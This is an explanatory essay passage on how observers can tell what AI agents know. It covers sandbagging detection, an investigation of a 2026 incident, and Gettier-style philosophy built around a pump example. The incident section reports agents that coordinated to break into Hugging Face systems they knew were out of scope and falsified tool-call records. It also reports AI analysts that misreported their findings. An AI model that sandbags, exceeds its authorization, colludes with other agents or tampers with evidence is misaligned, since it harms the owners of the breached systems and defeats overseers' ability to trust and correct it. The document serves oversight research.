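| 1% | 93% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 11% |

A clean result is more useful in this example. Of the 865 models that pass, 10 sandbag, or about 1.2%, down from 5% before the test. This assumes the test catches 80% of sandbagging models, including those that try to evade it.

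Detection rates can vary widely with the way a model sandbags. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a detector for answer patterns that don't fit a model's overall score. The researchers set its threshold so that it flagged 10% of 171 genuine models. At that threshold, the detector flagged 28 of 31 runs in which a model underperformed on targeted questions, but only 11 of 31 in which it underperformed uniformly. With 5% of models sandbagging, about 68% of flagged models would be benign if the sandbagging were targeted, and about 84% if it were uniform.

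A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. With the invented rates, 32 sandbagging models and about 10 benign ones would fail both tests, so only 23% of the models that failed both would be benign. But errors often aren't independent. Baobab, a benign model, looked suspicious in its transcripts, set off the probes and improved after training.

Evaluators also have little basis for estimating the error rates of most methods. According to *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026), the usual way to test a detector is to build one sandbagging model and measure how well the detector distinguishes it from an honest one. A single pair of models can't show how often the detector would wrongly flag other honest models.

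### Proving an ability and proving its absence

A demonstration can prove that an agent has an ability, provided that luck is not a plausible explanation and the test didn't supply the answer, as the tic-tac-toe test did. A single failure can't prove that the agent lacks the ability, and even many failures can't if the agent might be sandbagging.

An auditor can argue that an agent lacks an ability by showing that the agent's permissions don't allow the action, that it keeps failing after training on correct demonstrations, or that it fails even when success would bring it something it clearly wants. The last argument requires the auditor to know what the agent wants, and a patient agent might give up a small reward to keep a useful ability hidden.

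Similarly, if an agent wrote down a fact before acting, it was in some sense aware of that fact, but the lack of a note doesn't show that it was unaware.

### What OpenAI's agents knew

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark coordinated over an unsanctioned message board to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to establish what the agents were thinking, and reported their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

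They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it, which ruled out most of the methods described so far. They had to infer what the agents knew from what the agents had written at the time.

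At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On their third visit, OpenAI provided a much fuller set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had posted each one. They found 93, and concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

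Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents knew the attack was outside the scope of their task. They found strong evidence that agents often described their own or others' behaviour as unintended, and no case in which an agent decided that the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

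Some agents also treated certain unwanted actions as worse than others. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied. This suggests that their judgements about what was acceptable sometimes affected their choices, although both were already using a system without authorization.

The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts, sampled from the earlier, selected set, to see whether agents understood that their conduct was unintended. Even if they checked 30 and found no agent that thought the attack was allowed, up to about 10% of the agents in that set could have thought so. Some agents may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had sometimes included collaborating with other agents. The investigators call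 their answers preliminary and say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

The agents knew much less about what their actions would achieve. Many believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by forbidden means. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such check, so agents that had already worked out their answers could have submitted them for full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents joined the attack, often without a clear idea of how the attack would help. Many of them hoped to learn how the scorer worked. An investigator can therefore find that an agent knew an action was unwanted without finding that it knew what the action would achieve.

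### Altered records and an AI analyst

The agents believed that a scorer existed, which gave them a reason to tamper with the evidence. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents deliberately falsified records of tool calls. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique, and none hid a larger plan. A successful attempt might leave nothing to find, but the investigators think it unlikely that agents went from crude tests to perfect concealment without leaving any intermediate cases.

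A false record of a tool call can mislead an investigator about what an agent did or saw, but it does less to undermine the conclusion that agents knew the attack was out of scope. That conclusion relies mainly on their written reasoning, and the investigators found no sign that agents had tried to manipulate it. One agent seemed to doubt that anyone recorded its thoughts. If agents didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning, they had less motive to disguise it.

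The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5% or so of the agents in the attack. One of these analysts left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When an agent gave a malicious software change a harmless-sounding description, the analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive.

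The investigators saw no case of an analyst lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They spot-checked what they could. Their readers can check less, because OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute has since introduced Transect, an open-source tool meant to help evaluators check their interpretation of an agent's work against the transcript.

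An unreliable analyst weakens findings that a behavior was rare more than findings that it occurred. If the analyst produces a passage in which an agent calls the attack out of scope, a person can confirm this by reading the passage. But the investigators' finding that agents very rarely reasoned about evading detection by humans depends on the analyst having noticed such reasoning wherever it occurred. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and the later search that found 96 cases still missed some that the investigators already knew about.

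## Why justified true belief may fall short of knowledge in a machine

An investigator may establish that the pump agent believed valve A would probably stop the leak, that this belief was true, and that the agent had good grounds for it. On the classical definition of knowledge, the agent then knew it. Almost all epistemologists now reject that definition, because someone can have good grounds for a belief and still be right only by luck.

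### Gettier's argument and a stuck gauge

Edmund Gettier argued in a short 1963 paper that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In one of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where another friend, Brown, is, but he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith justifiably believes his conclusion, and it is true, yet he doesn't seem to know it.

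The argument has four premises:

1. Someone can have good reason to believe something false, as Smith does about the Ford.
2. If someone has good reason to believe P and correctly infers Q from it, they also have good reason to believe Q.
3. A false P can imply a true Q.
4. When Q is true only by coincidence, someone who inferred it from a false P doesn't know Q.

It follows that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. A few philosophers reject the first premise and hold that false beliefs are never justified. This keeps the definition intact, but an observer would then have to establish that a belief was true before calling it justified.

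In the agent's version, valve A has a 0.7 chance of stopping the leak when the pressure is below 5 bar and a 0.2 chance when it is higher. The engineer has a 0.5 chance of stopping it in either case. The pressure is below 5 bar on 80% of days. The gauge worked for three years, then stuck at 4 bar eleven days ago, and today the pressure happens to be 4 bar. The agent, which has no record of the recent readings, looks at the gauge, concludes that the pressure is 4 bar, and infers that valve A will probably stop the leak. Both conclusions are true, but the agent would have drawn the same ones if the pressure had been 6 bar.

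Such cases are much older than Gettier's paper. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a traveller who mistakes a mirage for water and then finds real water under a rock at the same spot. In Bertrand Russell's version, from the 1920s, someone looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) describes a soldier in a tank whose data feed shows civilians in front of a target. An enemy has faked the feed to stop her from firing, but civilians really are there.

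*Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019), which concerns machines that reason by formal argument, replies that Smith does know, but only weakly. It grades knowledge from 1 (more likely than not) to 5 (certain) and gives Smith a 1, because his evidence supports nothing stronger. This doesn't help much with the gauge, because an agent with a working gauge would have the same reading and the same argument, so it would presumably get the same grade as the agent that was lucky.

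### Truth, belief and justification in a machine

Truth is the easiest condition for a machine to meet, because whether a belief about the pump is true depends on the pump, not on what holds the belief. An observer can check the pressure with a second gauge. The claim "Valve A will probably stop the leak" is harder to check, because it is true whenever the chance is above 0.5. If the chance is 0.7, the claim is still true on the three occasions in ten when the leak continues.

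Belief is harder to verify, because the classical definition requires outright belief. One test is to offer the agent a reliable second reading in exchange for a small reduction in the chance of a repair. Let c be the probability the agent gives to the pressure being below 5 bar. If c is at least 0.6, its best choice without a second reading is valve A. The second reading would help only if the pressure is high, because the agent would then go to the engineer instead, raising the chance of a repair from 0.2 to 0.5. Before any reduction, the agent should therefore expect the reading to raise the chance of a repair by 0.3(1 − c). If it closes valve A and turns down the reading when the reduction is 0.01, c must be at least about 0.97. No particular value of c marks the start of outright belief, but this agent is close to treating the pressure as settled.

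Some philosophers doubt that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford's example is Albert, who answers most questions in a history quiz correctly while thinking he is guessing. Radford held that Albert knows when Queen Elizabeth died but doesn't believe his own answer. Others say Albert has a belief he is unaware of, or that he doesn't know. Similarly, if an agent reports low confidence in valve A but reliably picks it when the pressure is low, we can ask whether it knows something it doesn't believe.

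Others doubt that language models have beliefs of the right kind. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that these models have no internal place where claims can be "tested, withdrawn, or defended". This argument is harder to maintain for an agent that takes a second reading, drops its first conclusion and calls the engineer, because the agent at least behaves as if it had tested a claim and withdrawn it. Whether that behaviour is enough depends on what belief is, but an observer who measures only the probabilities that guide an agent's choices can leave that question open.

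Philosophers also disagree about what justification is. Internalists think it depends only on states inside the believer, such as its evidence, so an observer would examine the agent's transcript and activations. Externalists also allow outside facts, such as how often a process produces true beliefs, so an observer would examine the gauge's record too. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models come close to externalist justification because they reliably pass on information, but that they lack a reflective grasp of the reasons for it. Hila thinks only reflective justification produces knowledge, so on this view a language model at the pump wouldn't know the pressure even with a working gauge.

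Neither side requires the agent to have defended its belief. Most people know that five plus five is ten but would struggle to justify it. But the belief must be based on the good evidence. In the encyclopedia's example, Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then decides that it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. Similarly, an agent might have a gauge reading in its input but choose to close valve A only because that option came first in a list. An observer can test for this by changing the reading. If the agent closes valve A just as readily at 6 bar as at 4, its choice wasn't based on the gauge.

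The software around a model can also break the link between a belief and its evidence. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that common agent frameworks erase the distinction between what a system observed and what a model generated. A statement can then be treated as knowledge even though nothing connects its justification to the fact that would make it true. The paper calls this an architectural form of the Gettier problem. For example, if an agent's pressure tool filled in missing readings with a language model's guesses, a guess of 4 bar would reach the agent in the same format as a measurement.

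An observer should also check whether the agent was careless before attributing its true belief to luck. If the agent had a log showing exactly 4 bar for eleven days while the pump ran at varying speeds, it had evidence that the gauge was stuck. Its belief would then be true but arguably not justified, so it wouldn't count as knowledge even under the classical definition.

### What it is to know a probability

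An agent that gives valve A a 0.7 chance of stopping the leak doesn't believe outright that the leak will stop, so at most it can know the chance. Even a much higher chance may not make the prediction knowledge. Someone who holds one lottery ticket in a thousand can be almost sure of losing, but many philosophers deny that they know it before the draw. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) raises a related worry about people who rely on accurate machine-learning models. Their beliefs may be true by luck, as in Gettier cases, except that the luck is in the process that forms the belief instead of in the surroundings. The paper compares these beliefs to ones based on purely statistical evidence. If that comparison is right, an agent that is sure of valve A because it works 99.9% of the time still may not know that the leak will stop.

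A claim about a chance is also incomplete until someone says which facts it takes as given. Suppose the pressure is below 5 bar on 80% of days, and valve A works 70% of the time on those days and 20% of the time on the rest. Over all days it works 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60% of the time. For an observer who has fixed a simulator's random numbers in advance, the chance on a given run is 0 or 1. An agent that ignores the gauge and says 0.6 may know the average for all days, while an agent that reads a working gauge and says 0.7 may know the chance at today's pressure.

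Whether evidence justifies a belief also depends on how precise the belief is. Suppose the agent's evidence is that valve A stopped 70 of 100 leaks at low pressure. This supports a chance of success between about 0.61 and 0.79. It is good evidence that the valve is a better option than the engineer, but weak evidence that the chance is 0.7 rather than 0.68. An observer who asks whether the agent "knew the probability" should therefore say how close the agent's estimate had to be.

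An agent can be lucky in its evidence or in the outcome. It might take its estimate of a 0.7 chance of success from the manual for a different pump, whose valve happens to work equally often. This is a Gettier case about a probability, whether or not the leak stops. An agent that has measured the chance properly can know it even if the repair fails.

### Attempts to repair the definition

The simplest repair is to require that the belief not rest on anything false. This seems to give the right answer about the gauge, since the agent relied on the false assumption that the gauge was working. But a trained network may go directly from the reading to the valve without representing that assumption, in which case there is no false premise to find. The encyclopedia illustrates the same objection with a man who looks at a field and sees a robot that looks exactly like a dog, while a real dog is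 hidden elsewhere in the field. His belief that there is a dog in the field is true by luck, and he doesn't seem to have inferred it from anything.

A second approach replaces justification with reliability, defining knowledge as true belief from a process that usually produces true beliefs. This suits machines, because it doesn't require them to grasp any reasons. But in the pump example, it is unclear how to describe the process. The gauge has been right on 1,090 of the past 1,100 days, or 99%, but on only 1 of the 11 days since it stuck. The process is therefore reliable if described as "reading this gauge" and unreliable if described as "reading this gauge since it stuck", and nothing about the agent determines which description to use.

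The standard counterexample to reliability is Barn County, where the roadside is full of facades that look like real barns to a passing driver. Henry, who doesn't know about the facades, happens to look at the only real barn and believes it is a barn. His eyesight is reliable, but he seems to have been lucky. The example also counts against a simple causal theory, which requires the fact to cause the belief. That theory handles the gauge correctly, because today's pressure didn't cause the reading, but it allows Henry's belief to count as knowledge, because the real barn caused it.

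Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge must be sensitive, meaning that the believer wouldn't hold the belief if it were false. The agent fails this condition because it would still believe the pressure was 4 bar if it were 6. The main objection to the condition comes from Keith DeRose and applies even to an agent with a working gauge. When the gauge works, the agent's belief that the pressure is 4 bar is sensitive. Its belief that the pressure isn't 6 bar with somebody faking a reading of 4 is not, because if that belief were false, the agent would see a reading of 4 and still hold it. So the agent would know that the pressure is 4 bar without knowing that it isn't 6 bar behind a fake reading, although the second follows immediately from the first. Most epistemologists reject sensitivity for this reason.

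Ernest Sosa suggested safety instead. A belief is safe if it is true in every nearby possible situation where the believer holds it. The stuck gauge makes the agent's belief about valve A unsafe, since the pressure is too high on one day in five. But if a regulator holds the pressure at 4 bar and hardly ever fails, the belief is true in every nearby situation and therefore safe, even though the agent is still reading a broken gauge.

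Juan Comesaña argues that a belief can be knowledge without being safe. In his example, a host gives a guest accurate directions to a party but has arranged to move it if a man named Michael turns up. The guest nearly came in a realistic Michael costume. He seems to know where the party is, yet he could easily have been wrong. A defender of safety can reply that the situation in which he wears the costume isn't near enough to count, but then needs to explain what "near" means.

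Virtue theories require a belief to be true because of the believer's own ability. Sosa calls such a belief "apt" and counts it as knowledge. He compares belief to archery. One gust may blow a skilled archer's arrow off course and another may blow it back, so that it hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. The pump agent reads the gauge competently, but its belief is true because of a coincidence, so it isn't apt. Barn County remains awkward for this view. Sosa accepts that Henry knows he is looking at a barn and says Henry lacks only a better, reflective kind of knowledge.

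Whether a machine can have an intellectual virtue depends on the theory of virtue. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) notes that Sosa extends apt belief to animals, whereas Linda Zagzebski holds that a virtue includes a desire to be in contact with reality. A system in which one program proposes answers and another checks them has no such desire, so the paper concludes that on Zagzebski's account its results aren't knowledge, however reliable they are. On that account neither a working gauge nor a stuck one has knowledge, so the account can't help an observer tell them apart.

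*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies Sosa's idea to language models that act correctly but explain their actions wrongly, and concludes that they can succeed without skill. A wrong explanation is only weak evidence that an agent lacks skill, though, because its choice and its explanation may have separate causes.

Zagzebski also gave a general argument that adding a condition to justified true belief won't make it knowledge unless that condition guarantees truth. She starts with a justified false belief that meets the new condition, then changes the facts so that the belief is true by luck. Suppose engineers require the gauge to pass a self-test every morning. One day it passes, but an hour later it sticks at 4 bar and the pressure rises to 6. The agent's belief that the pressure is 4 bar is now justified but false. If the pressure then falls to 4 bar, the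 belief is still justified and is now true, but only by luck. A stricter self-test makes such days rarer but can't rule them out.

Requiring that the belief isn't true by luck could rule out too much, because some luck is harmless. Someone who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and learns from it was lucky to win but still gains knowledge. An agent may likewise be lucky that its developers gave it an accurate manual. The definition would have to distinguish this kind of luck from the luck in the stuck gauge case without mentioning knowledge.

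Timothy Williamson concludes that the search for a definition of knowledge was a mistake. In his view, knowledge is more basic than justification or evidence, and someone's evidence consists of exactly what they know. The agent's evidence would then include the fact that the gauge reads 4, but not that the pressure is 4 bar. This account describes the case well, but it gives an observer no independent test for knowledge. Williamson accepts that knowledge must be safe, but says that we may have to decide whether somebody knows something before we can decide whether their belief is safe.

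### Definitions for language models

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that researchers could try to test on a language model. It also reports a survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, who rated each definition from 1 to 5. The table counts a 4 or 5 as agreement and a 1 or 2 as disagreement.

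| What the model must do to know p | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Believe p, which is true, along with everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Believe p, which is true, with a justification that people can at least partly trace | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Have p in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
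| Believe p, which is true, for reasons that aim only at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Believe p in a way that leads to correct predictions about relevant matters | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The percentages are rough because, with about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, one person's answer changes a result by two or three points. The survey also left out the first definition's consistency requirement, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their wording of the last definition misled some respondents.

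An example with a small model, Llama-3-8B, shows how much the choice of definition matters. The model said that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model fails the first definition. When asked to reason step by step, it correctly explained why platypuses are mammals, which satisfies the second definition. The model also satisfies the last definition, because "mammals don't lay eggs" leads to correct predictions nearly all the time.

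None of this testing would expose the stuck gauge. The agent's beliefs about the pressure and the valve are true and can be perfectly consistent, and an observer can trace them to the gauge. Even the fourth definition, as Fierro and colleagues formalize it, requires only a true belief with the right motive, which an agent could have while reading a broken instrument. Their explanation is stricter than the formula, since it requires the model to reach the truth as a result of aiming at it.

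The survey also asked about knowledge in general:

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Language models know things now | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Language models could know things in theory | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |
| Knowledge needs a different definition for non-humans | 33% different, 30% same | 44% different, 34% same |

Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that anything non-human can know, so most of the doubt is about language models rather than non-humans in general. These answers are from 2024, before most of the agents tested in this field's recent experiments existed, and opinions about what models know may have changed since.

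Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the sense of the philosopher Martin Davies, which concerns the causal structure that explains a system's behaviour. An observer who adopts this view would look for that structure inside the model instead of asking the model for reasons.

### Looking for knowledge in physical systems

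In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), Flint asks what it means, at the level of physics, for a region of space to gain knowledge. In a discussion of *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), he explains that he asks because he would want to know if his robot vacuum cleaner had unexpectedly built a model of human psychology. A deceptive system might lie about this or lose bets on purpose to seem less capable, so he wants a definition that an observer can apply directly to the system's internals.

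He tries four definitions and finds a counterexample to each. The first is that a region gains knowledge as it comes to resemble its surroundings, the way a map resembles a coastline. But a computer can store the same map as zeros and ones, which look nothing like a coastline.

The second uses mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

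where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Let X be whether the pressure is below 5 bar and Y whether the gauge says so. With the pressure low on 80% of days, H(X) is 0.72 bits. For a working gauge, H(Y) and H(X, Y) are also 0.72, so the mutual information is 0.72 bits. For a stuck gauge, H(Y) is 0 and so is the mutual information. This definition therefore does separate the two gauges, but only because it considers many days. A single reading has no mutual information with anything.

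Flint objects that mutual information is almost everywhere. Light that bounces off people and strikes a rock alters some of the rock's electrons, so the rock carries a great deal of information about human affairs. The pump's metal casing also stretches slightly as the pressure rises, but few people would say that the casing knows the pressure.

The third definition counts only information in a digital abstraction layer, which is a way of grouping a system's physical states, such as into the zeros and ones in a computer, so that an observer can predict how the groups will change without knowing the underlying physics. This definition excludes the rock. But under it, a video camera that never stops recording would gain far more knowledge than a person, even though the person can build models and act on them.

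The fourth definition ties knowledge to action. Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* suggests measuring an agent's knowledge by how much worse it does when its situation is suddenly switched than it would have done in the new situation from the start. Suppose a go-kart that models the track is about to turn right when someone instantly replaces the bend with a left-hand one. The go-kart will take the new bend worse than if the bend had always been there, because it had committed to turning right. A go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall does equally well in both cases, so it shows no knowledge by this measure, even if it carries a recorder full of data.

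The pump agent gives clear numbers for this test. Suppose the pressure jumps from 4 to 6 bar after the agent has read the gauge but before it acts:

| | Chance of stopping the leak after the switch | Chance if the pressure had been 6 bar from the start | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working gauge | 0.2 (closes valve A) | 0.5 (calls the engineer) | 0.3 |
| Stuck gauge | 0.2 (closes valve A) | 0.2 (closes valve A) | 0 |

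The agent with the working gauge does worse after the switch because it had adjusted to the real pressure, while the other agent, which never had, does no worse. Here Flint's definition gives the same result as Gettier's argument.

In his counterexample, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. The crew seems to have gained knowledge even though no action depended on the map. The objection matters for his original purpose because a vacuum cleaner with an unused model of human psychology would be judged ignorant of psychology until it acted on that model.

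Some people think the definition survives these counterexamples. One commenter on Flint's work accepts that a rock knows about human affairs, since someone who examined it closely enough could recover the information. A more constructive defence treats mutual information as the most basic kind of knowledge and builds richer kinds on top of it. On this view, information is accessible relative to a goal if having it makes the system better at reaching that goal. The rock then has knowledge that serves no goal, while the crew has knowledge that would have helped it to navigate, and the basic definition doesn't have to account for every kind of knowledge. The drawback is that someone has to specify the system's actual or possible goals, and a deceptive agent's goals may be as hard to discover as its knowledge.

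### Two agents that differ only in luck

Gettier's argument can be turned against every method of finding out what an agent knows:

1. Agent 1 has a working gauge that reads 4 bar. Agent 2 is an exact copy whose gauge is stuck at 4. The pressure at both pumps is 4 bar.
2. Both agents receive the same input, so they have the same internal states, hold the same beliefs, give the same answers and close the same valve.
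3. Agent 1 knows that the pressure is 4 bar. Agent 2 is only lucky.
4. Anything an observer can learn by examining the agents in this situation is therefore the same for both.
5. So nothing an observer can learn that way shows whether an agent knows.

White-box access doesn't help tell the agents apart, since their activations are identical. This problem differs from that of ignorant forecasters who pass tests, because these agents have the same beliefs and differ only in what connects those beliefs to the pump. In the epistemic logic described earlier, the difference depends on whether the observer's model allows for a stuck gauge.

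The steps are valid, but the conclusion covers only observation of the agents in one situation. An observer can inspect the gauge, or change the pressure while leaving it alone:

| True pressure | Agent with working gauge | Agent with stuck gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bar | Believes 4, closes valve A | Believes 4, closes valve A |
| 3 bar | Believes 3, closes valve A | Believes 4, closes valve A |
| 6 bar | Believes 6, calls the engineer | Believes 4, closes valve A |

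At 3 bar the agents' beliefs differ but their actions don't, so an observer who relies on choices has to pick a change large enough to alter the best option. (The causal-model theorem for agents that adapt to many changes rests on a similar idea.)

Deliberate changes are much more efficient than waiting. If nobody interferes, the agent with the working gauge stops 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 66% of leaks, and the one with the stuck gauge stops 60%. An observer would need to see roughly 500 leaks at each pump to distinguish that difference clearly from chance, but a single test at 6 bar is enough to tell the agents apart.

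But an observer can test only a finite number of conditions. A gauge might work at every pressure in the test and stick only in freezing weather. If the observer draws 59 conditions at random and the agent is right in all of them, the observer can be about 95% confident that the agent is wrong in fewer than 5% of such conditions. That figure applies only to the set of conditions the observer drew from, so a sample taken entirely from summer days can't be used to estimate how often the agent is wrong in winter.

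The observer therefore has to decide which conditions to test, because measuring the agent cannot settle that choice. Philosophers who hold that knowing something means ruling out the relevant alternatives must likewise decide which alternatives are relevant. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who knows a model of phone by sight should be able to tell it from other models, but perhaps not from a replica made for a film. At the pump, a jammed needle is clearly relevant. A faked electronic signal may not be relevant for a garden pump, but it is for a water plant that hackers have attacked before.

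Testing is also more limited for past events. If an engineer replaced the gauge after the incident, changing the pressure now tests the new gauge. The investigator would have to rebuild the old conditions or rely on records that show when the readings stopped changing.

### Whether observers need more than reliability

An operator deciding whether to leave the agent in charge wants to know how often it is right and under which conditions. Once the operator has those facts, learning whether the agent "knew" the pressure would probably not change the decision. The philosopher Edward Craig suggested that people have the concept of knowledge because it helps them identify reliable informants, and if so, a good table of error rates serves that purpose better.

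In many everyday questions, "know" means only having a true belief, with or without justification. If someone planning a surprise party for Eugene asks whether he knows about it, they want to find out whether he believes there will be one, however he came to believe it. An investigator who asks whether the agent knew about valve A may likewise need to find out only whether it had a true belief about the valve.

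An operator doesn't seem to need the word "know" even to account for differences in stakes. Some philosophers think that knowing is harder when more depends on being right. In Jason Stanley's example, Hannah can say she knows that the bank will be open on Saturday when little depends on it, but not when she has an urgent bill to pay, although her evidence is the same. At the pump, a second reading is worth 0.3(1 − c) times the value of a repair. With c at 0.99, that is $3 if a continuing leak costs $1,000 and $30,000 if it costs $10 million. The operator can decide when to pay for the reading without settling whether the agent knows the pressure.

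The opposing view is that trust needs more than a good record. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* argues that people shouldn't rely on systems whose successes are systematically lucky. *Epistemological Fault Lines* denies that a language model is the sort of thing that could deserve trust, even when its answers are accurate. The first point is right about the stuck gauge, which has a 99% record but would be wrong at another pressure. But that is a reason to measure reliability under the right conditions. The second point gives an operator who already has those measurements no reason to change any decision about the pump.

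Hila's concern about reasons matters more in practice. People who accept reliable answers without understanding them lose some of their own ability to judge. An operator who has only the agent's figure of 0.7 can't tell when that figure will stop applying. An operator who also understands that the figure depends on the pressure, which the agent gets from a single gauge, can guess where it will fail before anyone has tested that condition. Nobody can test every condition, so operators have good reason to want an agent's grounds as well as its error rate.

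An observer assigning responsibility also has to look at the parts of knowledge separately. The two agents get the same blame score, as described at the start, because they hold the same probabilities. If the pressure is really 6 bar and the gauge is stuck, the agent that closes valve A still scores 0, because valve A was the best option according to its own probabilities. With the true probabilities, the score would be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is a reason to ask who was supposed to maintain the gauge. Similarly, the soldier in the tank is right to hold her fire, even though she doesn't know that there are civilians in front of her. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists dropping the demand for knowledge as one way to deal with such cases.

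Gettier-style luck rarely changes how much an agent is to blame, but the agent's beliefs and its grounds for them often do. An incident report that records only that the agent "knew the pressure was low" omits what a reader needs to assess the agent. It would be more useful to write that the agent believed the pressure was 4 bar, that this was correct, and that it had no reason to doubt the gauge it relied on, which had been stuck for eleven days.
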